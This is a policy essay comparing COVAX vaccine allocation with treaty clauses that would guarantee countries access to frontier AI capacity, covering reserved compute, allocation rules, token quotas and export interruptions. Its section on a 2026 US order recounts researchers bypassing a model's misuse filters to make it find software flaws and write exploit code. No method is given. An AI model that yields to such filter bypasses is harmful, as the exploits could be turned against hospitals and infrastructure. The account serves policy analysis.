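Electricity and land give a country more leverage because developers are short of places to put chips. A government could approve a 100-megawatt data centre on condition that local institutions can use 5% of its capacity. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 processor, including cooling and other equipment, those 5 megawatts would run roughly 3,600 processors, enough for 100 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. The government could enforce the condition by cutting off the data centre's power, which no vaccine recipient can do to a foreign factory. The developer could still switch off its own closed model, so the condition should let institutions run an open model on the same chips.

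This helps countries with spare power and reliable grids. Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in 2025, has both, as well as a great deal of money. Many of the countries that access clauses are meant to help have neither spare power nor a reliable grid. Hosts also compete, so a developer that dislikes one country's condition can build in another unless neighbouring countries agree on the same terms.

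#### Entry to the market

Love's proposal would be easy to adapt to AI. A group of countries could let a developer sell its models in their markets only if it signed an access contract with a treaty body. The EU's AI Act already applies safety and transparency rules to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Italy showed in 2023 that exclusion can work quickly. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, and the service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and age checks. OpenAI could make these changes easily, but Meta expected compliance with EU rules to be harder. In 2024 it withheld its new image-reading models from the EU because it found the rules unpredictable.

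A reserved share would cost a developer much more than a privacy notice. A developer whose chips were already fully used would lose 17.5% of its revenue at list prices if it gave away 10% of its capacity and sold another 10% at a 75% discount. It would rather leave any group of countries that supplied less revenue than that. It might abandon even a larger market if customers elsewhere were waiting for capacity, just as a vaccine maker could redirect its doses. A group containing the EU, India or Japan could plausibly demand 2% of capacity, half of it free and half at the same discount, which would cost the developer 1.75% of its revenue.

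The developer's government might also retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services, which fell mostly on American companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country demanding free capacity from the same companies would be taking a bigger risk.

### Trading access for restraint

States could instead offer the US or Chinese government something it wants, and leave it to deal with its own companies. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members gave up nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a similar agreement for chips. An international agency would check that each country supervised its frontier developers properly, and countries without the agency's certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could be easier to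 enforce than nuclear controls, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

Monitored access to models is attractive to trade because the provider can end it if a member breaks its promises. The provider can start with an older model, or with a narrow one that finds weaknesses in a hospital's software. A country that gets this access has less reason to build its own frontier model, and the provider may feel less pressure to race.

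Trading AI access for restraint has two serious weaknesses. First, many countries have little restraint to offer because, like Malawi, they were not going to train a frontier model anyway. In the virus exchange, by contrast, poor countries have something valuable to offer because the next outbreak could start in any of them. Second, the trade would favour the countries that need subsidised access least. These are countries that could become competitors, such as the Gulf states, or that control part of the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

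Poorer countries could offer useful policing, though. American developers want governments to act against resold accounts and organised distillation. A country could agree to investigate these, keep unmonitored chips out of its territory, and report serious misuse. Because a single permissive country could serve resellers everywhere, its promise would be worth something even if it had no AI industry. (The provider might decide that it could get the same result more cheaply by refusing to export the chips.)

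The other weakness is credibility. A member that has closed its AI programme may need years to rebuild it, while the provider can end access in an afternoon. The American order of June 2026 made this a practical concern. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) described access afterwards as "becoming a governance decision". Members would be sensible to give up their alternatives in stages, one after each period of reliable service, and to keep some capacity at home. Even that might fail if the provider's AI eventually gave it such an advantage that it could break the agreement without harming itself.

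### Binding a company by treaty

The law of the sea comes closest to binding a company directly by treaty. A company that wants to mine the international seabed under the UN convention needs a sponsoring member state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. For the most sought-after minerals, the company may have to propose two sites of similar value, and the Authority reserves one for developing countries or its own mining arm. A special chamber of an international tribunal can hear disputes over the contract.

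The Authority can demand this because member states have agreed that it controls the seabed. The United States never joined the seabed convention, and in April 2025 the American arm of a Canadian mining company applied to the US government for permission to mine in international waters without going through the Authority. AI developers need no such permission from an international body, because their data centres are on national territory, mostly in the United States, which has also left the WHO.

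An AI treaty would therefore still depend on a national law or a contract. A later government could repeal the law. A developer might sign a contract in return for a data centre site, market entry or payment. The contract could send disputes to arbitration, and courts in most countries will enforce arbitration awards. But it would probably excuse the developer if the developer's own government forbade the service.

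A deposit would cover part of that risk. If members' reserved capacity was worth $10 million a month, the developer could place $60 million with a bank outside its home country. The treaty body could draw on the money from the first day of an interruption, whatever the cause. It would pay for six months of service at the same price from a competitor that the government's order didn't cover.

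## Dividing a limited supply among countries

Even if every producer supplies its guaranteed share, the first deliveries won't be enough for everyone, and someone has to decide which countries get them. COVAX adopted a written rule for this before it had any vaccine, and dropped it after about a year of deliveries.

### COVAX's two phases

*WHO Concept for fair access and equitable allocation of COVID-19 health products* (WHO, 2020) describes a procedure in which a Joint Allocation Taskforce of WHO and Gavi staff would use a computer model to propose how many doses each member should get in each round. Independent experts would check the proposal, and Gavi would carry it out with UNICEF and other purchasing agencies. WHO set up the 12-member expert group in January 2021, according to its *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access* (2021).

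In the first phase, member countries would receive vaccine in proportion to their populations. Each would get enough for 3% of its people before any got more, and deliveries would then continue in steps until all had reached 20%, or less if they had asked for less. The WHO chose 3% because health workers made up at most about 3% of the population in the countries with data. A country with fewer health workers could give the remaining doses to older people.

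In the second phase, if vaccine was still very scarce, countries at higher risk would get their doses faster. A risk score would combine the threat from the virus (such as how many people each patient infected) with the weakness of the health system (such as how many hospital beds were full). The score would have had little effect, since COVAX (2020) told governments in its *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* that a low score would delay their doses by weeks, not months.

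The WHO's case for the population rule was mostly practical. In 2020 nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive or where the virus would be spreading by then. Population figures were available for every country and hard to dispute. Before joining, governments could work out what they would get, and manufacturers could see where their products would go.

### Ranking countries by harm prevented

Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020), a group made up mainly of philosophers and bioethicists, objected to the population rule that same month in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*. They argued that equal concern for people doesn't require identical treatment of countries whose needs differ. No one would divide HIV drugs by population and send as many to a country with few infections as to an equally large country with millions. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, also has phases:

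1. Doses go first to the countries where each dose would prevent the most premature death.
2. Once deaths have fallen to, say, the level of influenza, the ranking also counts how much each dose would reduce poverty and protect national income.
3. Finally, countries with the highest transmission rates come first, until every country has enough vaccine to stop the spread.

The measure of premature death is "standard expected years of life lost". For each death, it counts the years a person of that age could have expected to live, using one reference table for the whole world. Suppose the table gives a 40-year-old 50 more years and an 80-year-old 10. If 10,000 doses would prevent four deaths at 40 in one country or ten deaths at 80 in another, they would save 200 years of life in the first country and 100 in the second. The first country would therefore get the doses, although they would save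 fewer people there. Because the same table applies everywhere, the death of a 40-year-old in Malawi counts as much as one in Japan, where people live much longer.

Early deliveries illustrate the complaint about the population rule. COVAX sent its first shipment in February 2021 to Ghana, which had about 30 million people, 86,000 recorded cases and 700 deaths. Peru had 32 million people, 1.4 million cases and roughly 48,000 deaths, as *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* points out. These figures aren't enough to decide which country should have come first. Ghana may have missed many cases, and the Fair Priority Model counts the deaths a dose would prevent, which past deaths predict only roughly.

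Dividing doses by country before dividing them by person causes another problem. For example, two countries of 10 million people might each have enough vaccine for a million. If one has 500,000 people over 65 and the other has 2 million, the first can vaccinate all its older people and 500,000 others, while a million older people in the second get nothing. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* (Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2022) proposes a different method to address this.

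Emanuel and colleagues also reject allocating vaccine by the number of high-risk people, although doing so would fix this problem. A formula based on the number of health workers, older people and people with chronic illnesses would send less vaccine to poor countries, because they have few health workers and their people die younger.

*Combatting Covid-19* criticizes their own model as "gratuitously and unethically selective" for giving priority to preventing early deaths. It also says the model mostly tells countries how to choose among their own patients. This second criticism seems wrong, since the model's measures rank countries. The first is a real disagreement about whether an 80-year-old has the same claim to a dose as a 40-year-old.

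The model also depends on forecasts that governments could dispute, and a country might exaggerate its outbreak to get more vaccine. Emanuel and colleagues reply that governments have reasons not to exaggerate, because they want to reassure tourists and investors. That may be true of Thailand, but it is less convincing for a country with few tourists or investors.

Some evidence suggests that the simpler rule would have sacrificed little. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine*, a modelling study, found that dividing 2 billion doses by population in 2021 would be efficient and equitable. This is plausible because each country can give its first doses to the people most likely to die. However, Luna and Holzer (2025), in *What vaccine inequity has taught us*, describe allocation by health burden as the consensus among researchers.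 Luna helped write the Fair Priority Model, and they mainly cite its authors for this claim.

The population rule was reasonable in September 2020, when forecasts would have been little better than guesses. By mid-2021 governments had a year of data on deaths, and ignoring that data was much harder to justify.

### What COVAX allocated and what arrived

*COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines* (Yoo, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) tests the results in the most detail, using UNICEF's figures for 148 countries and territories. By 23 January 2022, COVAX had delivered 1.03 billion (61%) of the 1.68 billion doses it had allocated to them.

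Yoo and colleagues ranked the countries by income per head and calculated the value of the doses per resident in each. They summarised the pattern as a concentration index, which runs from −1 to 1. It is zero if the benefit doesn't vary with income, negative if poorer countries get more, and positive if richer ones do.

| COVAX doses | Index for doses allocated | Index for doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
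| Paid for by donors | −0.657 | −0.518 |
| Paid for by the countries themselves | 0.214 | 0.298 |
| All | −0.034 | −0.014 |

The donor-funded doses strongly favoured poorer countries, since richer countries weren't eligible for them. The index for all doses is close to zero, as expected under a population rule. It falls to about −0.25 when Yoo and colleagues count doses per person aged 65 or over, because poor countries have proportionally fewer older people.

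All three results became less favourable to poorer countries between allocation and delivery. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to differences in cold storage, warehouses and staff. However, allocations included doses that COVAX expected but might not yet have received, so some of the change must be due to late supply.

An average close to zero can also hide large differences between countries. Two doses each for 20% of the population would be 0.4 doses per person. These figures are from the same data:

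| Country | Doses allocated per person | Doses delivered per person |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Bangladesh | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Nigeria | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Ethiopia | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Chad | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Rwanda had received more than 18 times as many doses per person as its neighbour, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a gap that no rule for allocating doses by population would produce.

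### Purchases and donations outside the formula

COVAX's formula initially did not count vaccine that countries bought for themselves. Britain, which had ordered more than five doses per resident, still received 539,370 doses from COVAX. By December 2021, COVAX was directing its limited supply, where it could, to countries with low vaccination rates that probably had no other source. The independent experts had recommended this, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021).

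By then the experts had approved the allocation of 730 million doses, while people worldwide had received about 8 billion. Even a perfect formula would therefore have applied to less than a tenth of the world's vaccine. Most of the inequality arose in the remaining doses, which Yoo and colleagues' index leaves out.

Donors weakened the formula even within COVAX. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) reports that donated doses made up 60% of COVAX's deliveries in 2021 and that donors reserved many of them for countries of their choice. Suppose COVAX has 100 doses for two countries of equal size, and a donor has earmarked 60 of them for one. The other can get at most 40, even if the formula would give it 50.

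An AI reserve would face the same pressure. A government might offer computing time to its allies and want credit for it under the treaty. A simple defence would be to count any earmarked gift against the recipient's share, leaving more of the rest of the pool for other members. This works until a gift exceeds the recipient's share, so the treaty could cap the donor's credit at the size of that share.

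### Doses that countries refused

In December 2021 poorer countries refused more than 100 million doses from COVAX, a UNICEF official told the European Parliament. According to The Jerusalem Post, the official gave short shelf life as the main reason. Countries had also delayed deliveries because they didn't have enough fridges.

The refusals came in a month of record deliveries. UNICEF's *One year on* reports that the agency shipped 340 million doses that month, about as many as in the first nine months of the programme. Fewer doses were wasted than the 100 million refused. Selangor Journal reported that several countries had refused some of the same doses, and that about 15.5 million had probably been destroyed.

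A country can have good reason to refuse free vaccine. Many of the refused doses from the EU had less than ten weeks left before expiry when they arrived. If a country needs four weeks to clear and distribute a shipment and can then give 500,000 injections a week, it can use 3 million doses from a shipment with ten weeks left. If it accepts 5 million, it will have to destroy 2 million, probably in front of the press, while trying to persuade people that the vaccine is good.

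In January 2022, about 90 poorer countries also had 681 million doses that they had accepted but not yet used, according to the charity CARE. Some of the doses had only just arrived, but more than 30 countries had used fewer than half of those they had received.

A UNICEF survey that month found serious gaps in cold storage in 44 of the African Union's 55 member states. Taipei Times (2022) reported that 24 countries needed fridges and 22 needed walk-in freezers. These gaps mattered more because COVAX's main vaccine was now Pfizer's, which needs much colder storage than AstraZeneca's. Countries also lacked trained vaccinators, vaccination centres and systems for recording who had received a dose. Many people didn't want the vaccine, and false information about it spread widely.

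The WHO had expected some of this. Its 2020 plan allowed COVAX to pass doses that a country couldn't absorb to others and let that country catch up later. It also identified cold storage as probably the most urgent part of preparing for delivery. But the money and equipment came too slowly, and donors often gave countries little notice of what was coming.

### Delivery on request

In January 2022, COVAX had 436 million doses to allocate, but countries asked for only 100 million. It was the first time in 14 rounds that supply exceeded demand. WHO's *Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group (IAVG)* records that from April, countries received vaccine according to what they requested. The planned risk scores had been meant for severe scarcity, which had ended. The group's experts stopped approving each allocation and became advisers who reviewed the results every quarter.

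Requests are a good way to distribute a surplus, since a health ministry can estimate more accurately than a model in Geneva how many doses its clinics can give next month. But requests don't show which people still need protection. In 2022 low-income countries remained the furthest behind even though vaccine was plentiful, according to CEPI's *COVAX calls for urgent action to close vaccine equity gap*. During a shortage, delivery on request would also favour governments with enough staff to apply quickly.

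### Dividing 5 trillion tokens a day

In this example, only three countries share the free half of the AI reserve from the earlier illustration, 5 trillion tokens a day. The amounts are unrealistically large for so few people, but the proportions show how the rules differ.

The large country has 200 million people and a middling income. The poor country has 50 million people and unreliable electricity and internet. The small country has 5 million people and is well connected.

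One measure of need is the number of people who live far from a doctor: 40 million in the large country, 39 million in the poor one and 1 million in the small one. One measure of ability is the number of tokens that hospitals, schools and ministries could use per day with their current connections, software and staff: 6 trillion in the large country and 0.5 trillion in each of the others.

| Rule | Large country | Poor country | Small country |
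|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 3.92 trillion | 0.98 trillion | 0.10 trillion |
| By need | 2.50 trillion | 2.44 trillion | 0.06 trillion |
| By ability to use | 4.29 trillion | 0.36 trillion | 0.36 trillion |

Dividing the supply by population gives everyone about 19,600 tokens a day. Dividing it by need gives a resident of the poor country 48,750 and a resident of either other country 12,500. Dividing it by ability gives a resident of the small country about 71,000, ten times as many as a resident of the poor country gets.

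The poor country can't use what the first two rules give it. It would leave 0.48 trillion tokens a day unused under the population rule and 1.94 trillion under the need rule, which is 39% of the whole reserve. If the unused tokens go to the other two countries under the same rule, the result is identical in both cases: 4.39 trillion for the large country, 0.50 trillion for the poor one and 0.11 trillion for the small one. (The match is exact only because the large and small countries have the same need per person.)

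So the choice between the population and need rules does not change what the poor country gets. Better connections and more trained staff would increase its share by letting it use more tokens. If it could use 1.5 trillion tokens a day, the choice of rule would matter again, because it would get 0.98 trillion under the population rule and the full 1.5 trillion under the need rule.

Need is also harder to define for AI than for a vaccine. Distance from a doctor is a reasonable measure of need for a medical assistant, but not for AI used in schools or courts. Some other obvious measures, such as the number of hospitals or software developers, would reward countries that already have many of them. Emanuel and colleagues found the same mistake in the formula based on health workers.

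In an epidemic or a large cyberattack, the treaty body could estimate the harm that extra capacity would prevent, so the Fair Priority Model would fit fairly well. For everyday use, population is probably the better starting point, with two adjustments that the WHO considered for vaccines: a minimum amount for very small states that is large enough to be useful, and a cap on each country's share during a severe shortage.

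### Connections, languages and skills

Using AI depends on internet access and electricity, much as using some vaccines depended on cold storage. In 2025 only about a quarter of people in low-income countries used the internet. A weak mobile signal can carry a text answer of 1,000 tokens, which is about four kilobytes, but medical scans and video need much more bandwidth. A clinic with frequent power cuts might do better with a small open-weight model on a laptop, much as a clinic without a deep freezer did better with AstraZeneca's vaccine than with Pfizer's.

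Language affects both the quality of the answers and how much text a quota covers. Models usually perform worse in languages with little written material online, and may also split text in those languages into more tokens. In 2023 researchers at the University of Oxford found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers have since narrowed the gap for many languages, but equal quotas can still cover different amounts of text. If the poor country's main language needs three times as many tokens as the large country's, its 0.98 trillion tokens hold as much text as 0.33 trillion would in the large country. A treaty could correct for this by adjusting quotas according to how many tokens a standard set of documents takes in each language.

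Skills are likely to take the longest to develop. Besides tokens, a hospital needs someone to connect the model to its records, someone to decide which patient data may be sent off-site, and doctors who notice when an answer is wrong.

The clause could also require a minimum period of service for each model, as vaccine buyers can require a minimum shelf life. A hospital that spends six months testing a model gets little from it if the developer retires it ten weeks later.

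Emanuel and colleagues accept that fair allocation may depend on whether a country can use the vaccine, since doses that expire help nobody. They add that fairness may require helping poorer countries build the capacity they lack. Without that help, allocating by ability to use the supply would give the most to well-connected countries every year, and their lead would grow.

### Whether unused quota should return to the pool

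Unused computing time cannot be stored, so the poor country's spare tokens should go to someone else at once. If they return to the developer, which can sell them, the developer profits whenever a ministry's account takes another month to set up. Giving them to other members removes the developer's incentive to delay but creates one for the large country, which might vote against paying for the poor country's connections.

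If a country permanently lost any quota it did not use, a ministry could run pointless jobs in December to protect next year's tokens. A safer rule would release unused capacity minute by minute but leave the country's entitlement unchanged, perhaps with a review every few years.

Alternatively, the developer could sell the unused tokens and pay part of the income into a fund for the country that couldn't use them. Under the population rule, the poor country's unused 0.48 trillion tokens would be worth about $6.9 million a day at the list prices used earlier. A tenth of that would provide roughly $250 million a year for electricity, connections and training. However, the developer might not find buyers at that price. Because it would keep nine tenths of the proceeds, the clause would also need a deadline for opening accounts.

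Members could also trade. In September 2021 Gavi was considering how to let countries exchange COVAX doses. Computing time would be easier to exchange, because countries in different time zones are busy at different hours. A hospital system in Peru could trade its night-time capacity for Kenya's.

### Who should decide

COVAX was right to separate the staff who proposed an allocation from the experts who checked it. An AI treaty could copy this by having a secretariat run the allocation formula and an independent panel approve the result. Poorer members should have several seats on the panel, and developers should have none, since developers would gain from allocations that members couldn't use.

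The panel should publish the formula and its data. *Optimizing global COVID-19 vaccine allocation*, which simulated different ways of dividing the doses, relied on guesses about parts of COVAX's method because COVAX hadn't published the details of its algorithm. A government that gets less than it expected will find it easier to accept a calculation that its own statisticians can repeat.

COVAX left each government to decide who received the vaccine within its borders. Emanuel and colleagues mostly support this approach, because withholding doses from a badly run country punishes people who had no say in how it was run. They would make an exception for extreme cases, such as when a ruling elite hoards the supply.

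This argument is weaker for AI. A government can waste vaccines or give them to the wrong people, but it could use AI to read its citizens' messages. If quotas belonged to named institutions, like the discounts suggested earlier, the treaty body could suspend the quota of an institution that used its tokens for surveillance without cutting off the others. The developer would probably be the first to notice the misuse, but letting it suspend quotas would give it a way to take back capacity. The panel should therefore decide, with a short emergency suspension for cases that can't wait.

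## When the producing country stops exports

The government of the producing country can block exports even after a panel has approved a fair division of the supply and the manufacturer has signed a contract to deliver it. Supply contracts usually excuse a company whose own government blocks delivery, so the buyer receives nothing even though the contract remains valid.

### Vaccine exports in 2021

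In March 2021, as infections rose, India temporarily halted major exports of AstraZeneca's vaccine, according to a Reuters report carried by ABS-CBN News. UNICEF blamed trouble getting export licences for doses from the Serum Institute, on which COVAX depended for most of its early supply. India's government denied that it had banned exports. A government can stop shipments without a ban by not issuing export licences, which leaves the buyer with no order to challenge.

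Gavi's *COVAX updates participants on delivery delays for vaccines* (2021) warned lower-income countries on 25 March to expect delays through April. The estimates then grew:

| Date in 2021 | State of COVAX's supply |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Up to 90 million doses delayed |
| 17 May | About 65 million doses delivered, when at least 170 million were due |
| End of May | 140 million Serum Institute doses missing |
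| End of June (forecast) | 190 million doses missing |

The March figure comes from CTV News' *UN-backed vaccine delivery program warns of supply delays*, and the comparison for 17 May comes from *The COVAX Facility Will Deliver Its 65 Millionth Vaccine Dose This Week* by UNICEF's executive director, Fore (2021). The missing 190 million doses would have vaccinated 95 million people at two doses each. According to Rediff (2021), UNICEF counted only delays at the Serum Institute and expected to make up other delays by the end of June. The figure doesn't separate the government's hold from any production problems at the company, so it is an upper limit on how many doses COVAX had lost to the hold by then.

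COVAX could only ask richer countries for help. By late May it had pledges of more than 150 million doses, according to Gavi, but pledged doses took time to reach clinics. The Serum Institute resumed deliveries to COVAX in November.

The European Union used a lighter control. From the end of January 2021, companies with advance contracts to supply the EU needed permission to export vaccine doses made there. The EU exempted deliveries to COVAX and to the 92 countries that COVAX's donors supported. In March, Italy blocked the export of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. That was the only refusal in the scheme's first eight weeks, when governments approved 380 requests covering about 43 million doses, though companies may not have made requests they expected to be refused. Later in March, the EU let officials also consider whether the destination restricted its own exports and how many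 of its people were already vaccinated.

US priority rules made it harder for foreign vaccine factories to get supplies. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can attach a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must then fill it before unrated ones. American vaccine makers used rated orders for filters, bags and other materials. In April 2021 the chief executive of India's Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo. The United States had not imposed one, but filling rated orders first could leave suppliers with nothing to send to India. The shortage mainly threatened the Serum Institute's production of a second vaccine, Novavax's. In June the US government removed the ratings for three vaccines, including Novavax's and AstraZeneca's.

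The Act also covers services, so the US government could in principle place priority orders for computing time. Those orders could use up a reserved share of AI capacity even if no one restricted exports.

### What trade law and the Pandemic Agreement allow

The WTO's agreement on trade in goods, the GATT, generally prohibits export bans, but with wide exceptions. Article XI allows temporary restrictions to relieve a critical shortage of essential products. Article XX allows measures necessary to protect health. It also allows measures to deal with a short supply, provided they respect every member's right to an "equitable share" of the international supply. Article XXI makes an exception for essential security interests.

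India could plausibly have relied on the first two articles. A buyer that disagreed would have needed its government to bring a case. Such cases usually take well over a year and don't compensate for past losses.

Hosted AI is probably a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has no general ban on export restrictions. A WTO member cut off from a model would therefore have an even weaker case than one waiting for vaccines.

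The Pandemic Agreement adds little. Article 12.5(f) requires the unfinished annex to be implemented "in a manner to facilitate the manufacture and export" of vaccines, treatments and tests. Article 13 creates a supply network that will work to remove barriers to access and collaborate on stockpiles. The parties address export restrictions in one sentence of Article 14.4, where they only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. None of these articles bars a government from stopping the WHO's 20% share at the border.

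### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

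Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). So it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

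Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

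Foreign users of Mythos 5 had less certainty about access. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the US government how to widen access for its international partners. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, but the order made no exception for allies.

### Trusted partners and Chinese models

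At the G7 summit in France that week, delegates asked the US Commerce Secretary about exempting "trusted partners". Rose and colleagues reported that these could be countries or companies. French officials argued that withholding the models would weaken allies' ability to defend their energy, water and health networks (Al Majalla, *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*). President Macron expected progress on broadening access in the coming weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

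Who qualifies depends on whether the scheme admits countries or companies as partners. If France is the partner, every French hospital might qualify, but if the partners are companies, Washington can admit one French bank and refuse another. In both cases, Washington can withdraw the partner's exemption. A list of trusted allies would also leave out most of the countries that access clauses are meant to help.

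China made a different offer on 17 June, as the summit ended. Its top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that China was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited all countries to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) linked this offer to China's supply of cheap or free models. Recipients could keep any weights that China released, but China could cut off hosted access, as Washington had, or stop releasing new models.

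Many users have already switched to Chinese open-weight models. According to Lawfare, in late 2024 these models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but in 2026 they accounted for about 61% of the usage among its top models. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily and may care more about price than most users, so the share elsewhere is probably lower.

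### Government access before release

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. In it, he asked security agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Reddy observes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

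The second was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first released it on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can't treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it.

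An access clause with a delivery deadline would have to allow for this review. If members were entitled to a model 30 days after its public release, a long preview could give American partners a lead of several months without breaking the clause. Counting the 30 days from the first use by anyone outside the developer and the government's testers would prevent this, though the American government would probably want an exception for security work.

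### How the two interruptions differed

| | Indian vaccine, 2021 | Anthropic's models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost supply | COVAX members and other foreign buyers | All users of both models, including Americans |
| Speed | Deliveries dried up over weeks | Within hours |
| Stated reason | Need for vaccine at home | National security |
| What users kept | Doses already delivered | Older models and past answers |
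| Substitutes | Few, since richer buyers had reserved most other vaccine | Rivals' models and open-weight models |
| Length | About eight months for COVAX | 19 days |

The substitutes made the AI interruption much less harmful. A company could switch from Fable 5 to an older Claude model or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same evening, with some loss of quality. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) describes two new products, a vulnerability-finding tool from China's 360 Security and a system from Tokyo's Sakana AI that combines several existing models to match Fable 5 on benchmarks. Sakana's approach avoids training a frontier model, but it still needs access to the models it combines. An order covering every American developer would have left companies with much worse options.

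The reasons also differed, which affects which remedies would work. India was short of vaccine, so more factories or a stockpile would have reduced its reason to stop exports. The United States was concerned about who could use Fable 5, not about a shortage of it, so building more data centres or paying more for access would not have addressed that concern.

### The security argument and its critics

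There is a serious case for fast, broad controls. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone finds a reliable technique for bypassing Fable 5's filters, a hostile intelligence service could use it against hospitals and power grids, including those of the countries demanding access. Announcing controls a week in advance would give that service a week to use the technique. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the technique as enabling "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Reuters reported that officials feared use by military intelligence in China and Russia.

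Anthropic disputed the facts. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could repeat the test. The government's letter contained no details of its concern. If the result is right, Chinese users already had the ability that the order withheld.

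The order was also very broad for its purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Lawyers disagree about whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Someone using a hosted model never sees the weights, though the government could reply that distillation extracts some of the model's abilities. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing this to ordinary software. A programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the finished program, but the rules still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives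 passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law might not be enough. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

Some critics doubted that security was the motive. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system "arbitrary" and linked the order to the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on rival models with comparable cyber abilities. This counts against the security explanation, although two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6.

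The case for the controls is strongest for a future model with a dangerous ability that no other model has. For Fable 5, the public evidence better supports a quick repair than a worldwide shutdown. A workable access clause would need to allow interruptions for quick repairs and make worldwide shutdowns much harder.

### Production and copies in several countries

Article 10 of the Pandemic Agreement encourages vaccine production in more regions, so that one government can't stop most of the supply. For AI, moving data centres to other countries isn't enough, because the June order applied according to the user's nationality. Anthropic would have had to cut off a French user even if the model ran on a server in Paris. Members need developers under different governments, or models whose weights they already hold.

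Spreading out the data centres does protect against the effects of an attack. Stauffacher (2026) reports in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 caused banking, payment and transport outages in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

A secured copy of closed weights held abroad, under the kind of licence discussed earlier, would remain usable after an order to stop serving foreigners only if local staff could run it without the developer's help. The American government could also refuse to let the weights leave the country. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, so the government's legal position would be stronger than for an order to stop service. Export permission would therefore have to be in place beforehand, while relations were good. The International Atomic Energy Agency set a precedent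 with uranium. It owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails, and it arranged storage and transit terms before anyone needed the fuel.

### What a ministry could store

A health ministry can store vaccine in a freezer, but it can't store a hosted model's answers to questions that won't come up until next year. Some work can be done early. For example, a hospital that uses a strong model to check its software today keeps the list of repairs after losing access.

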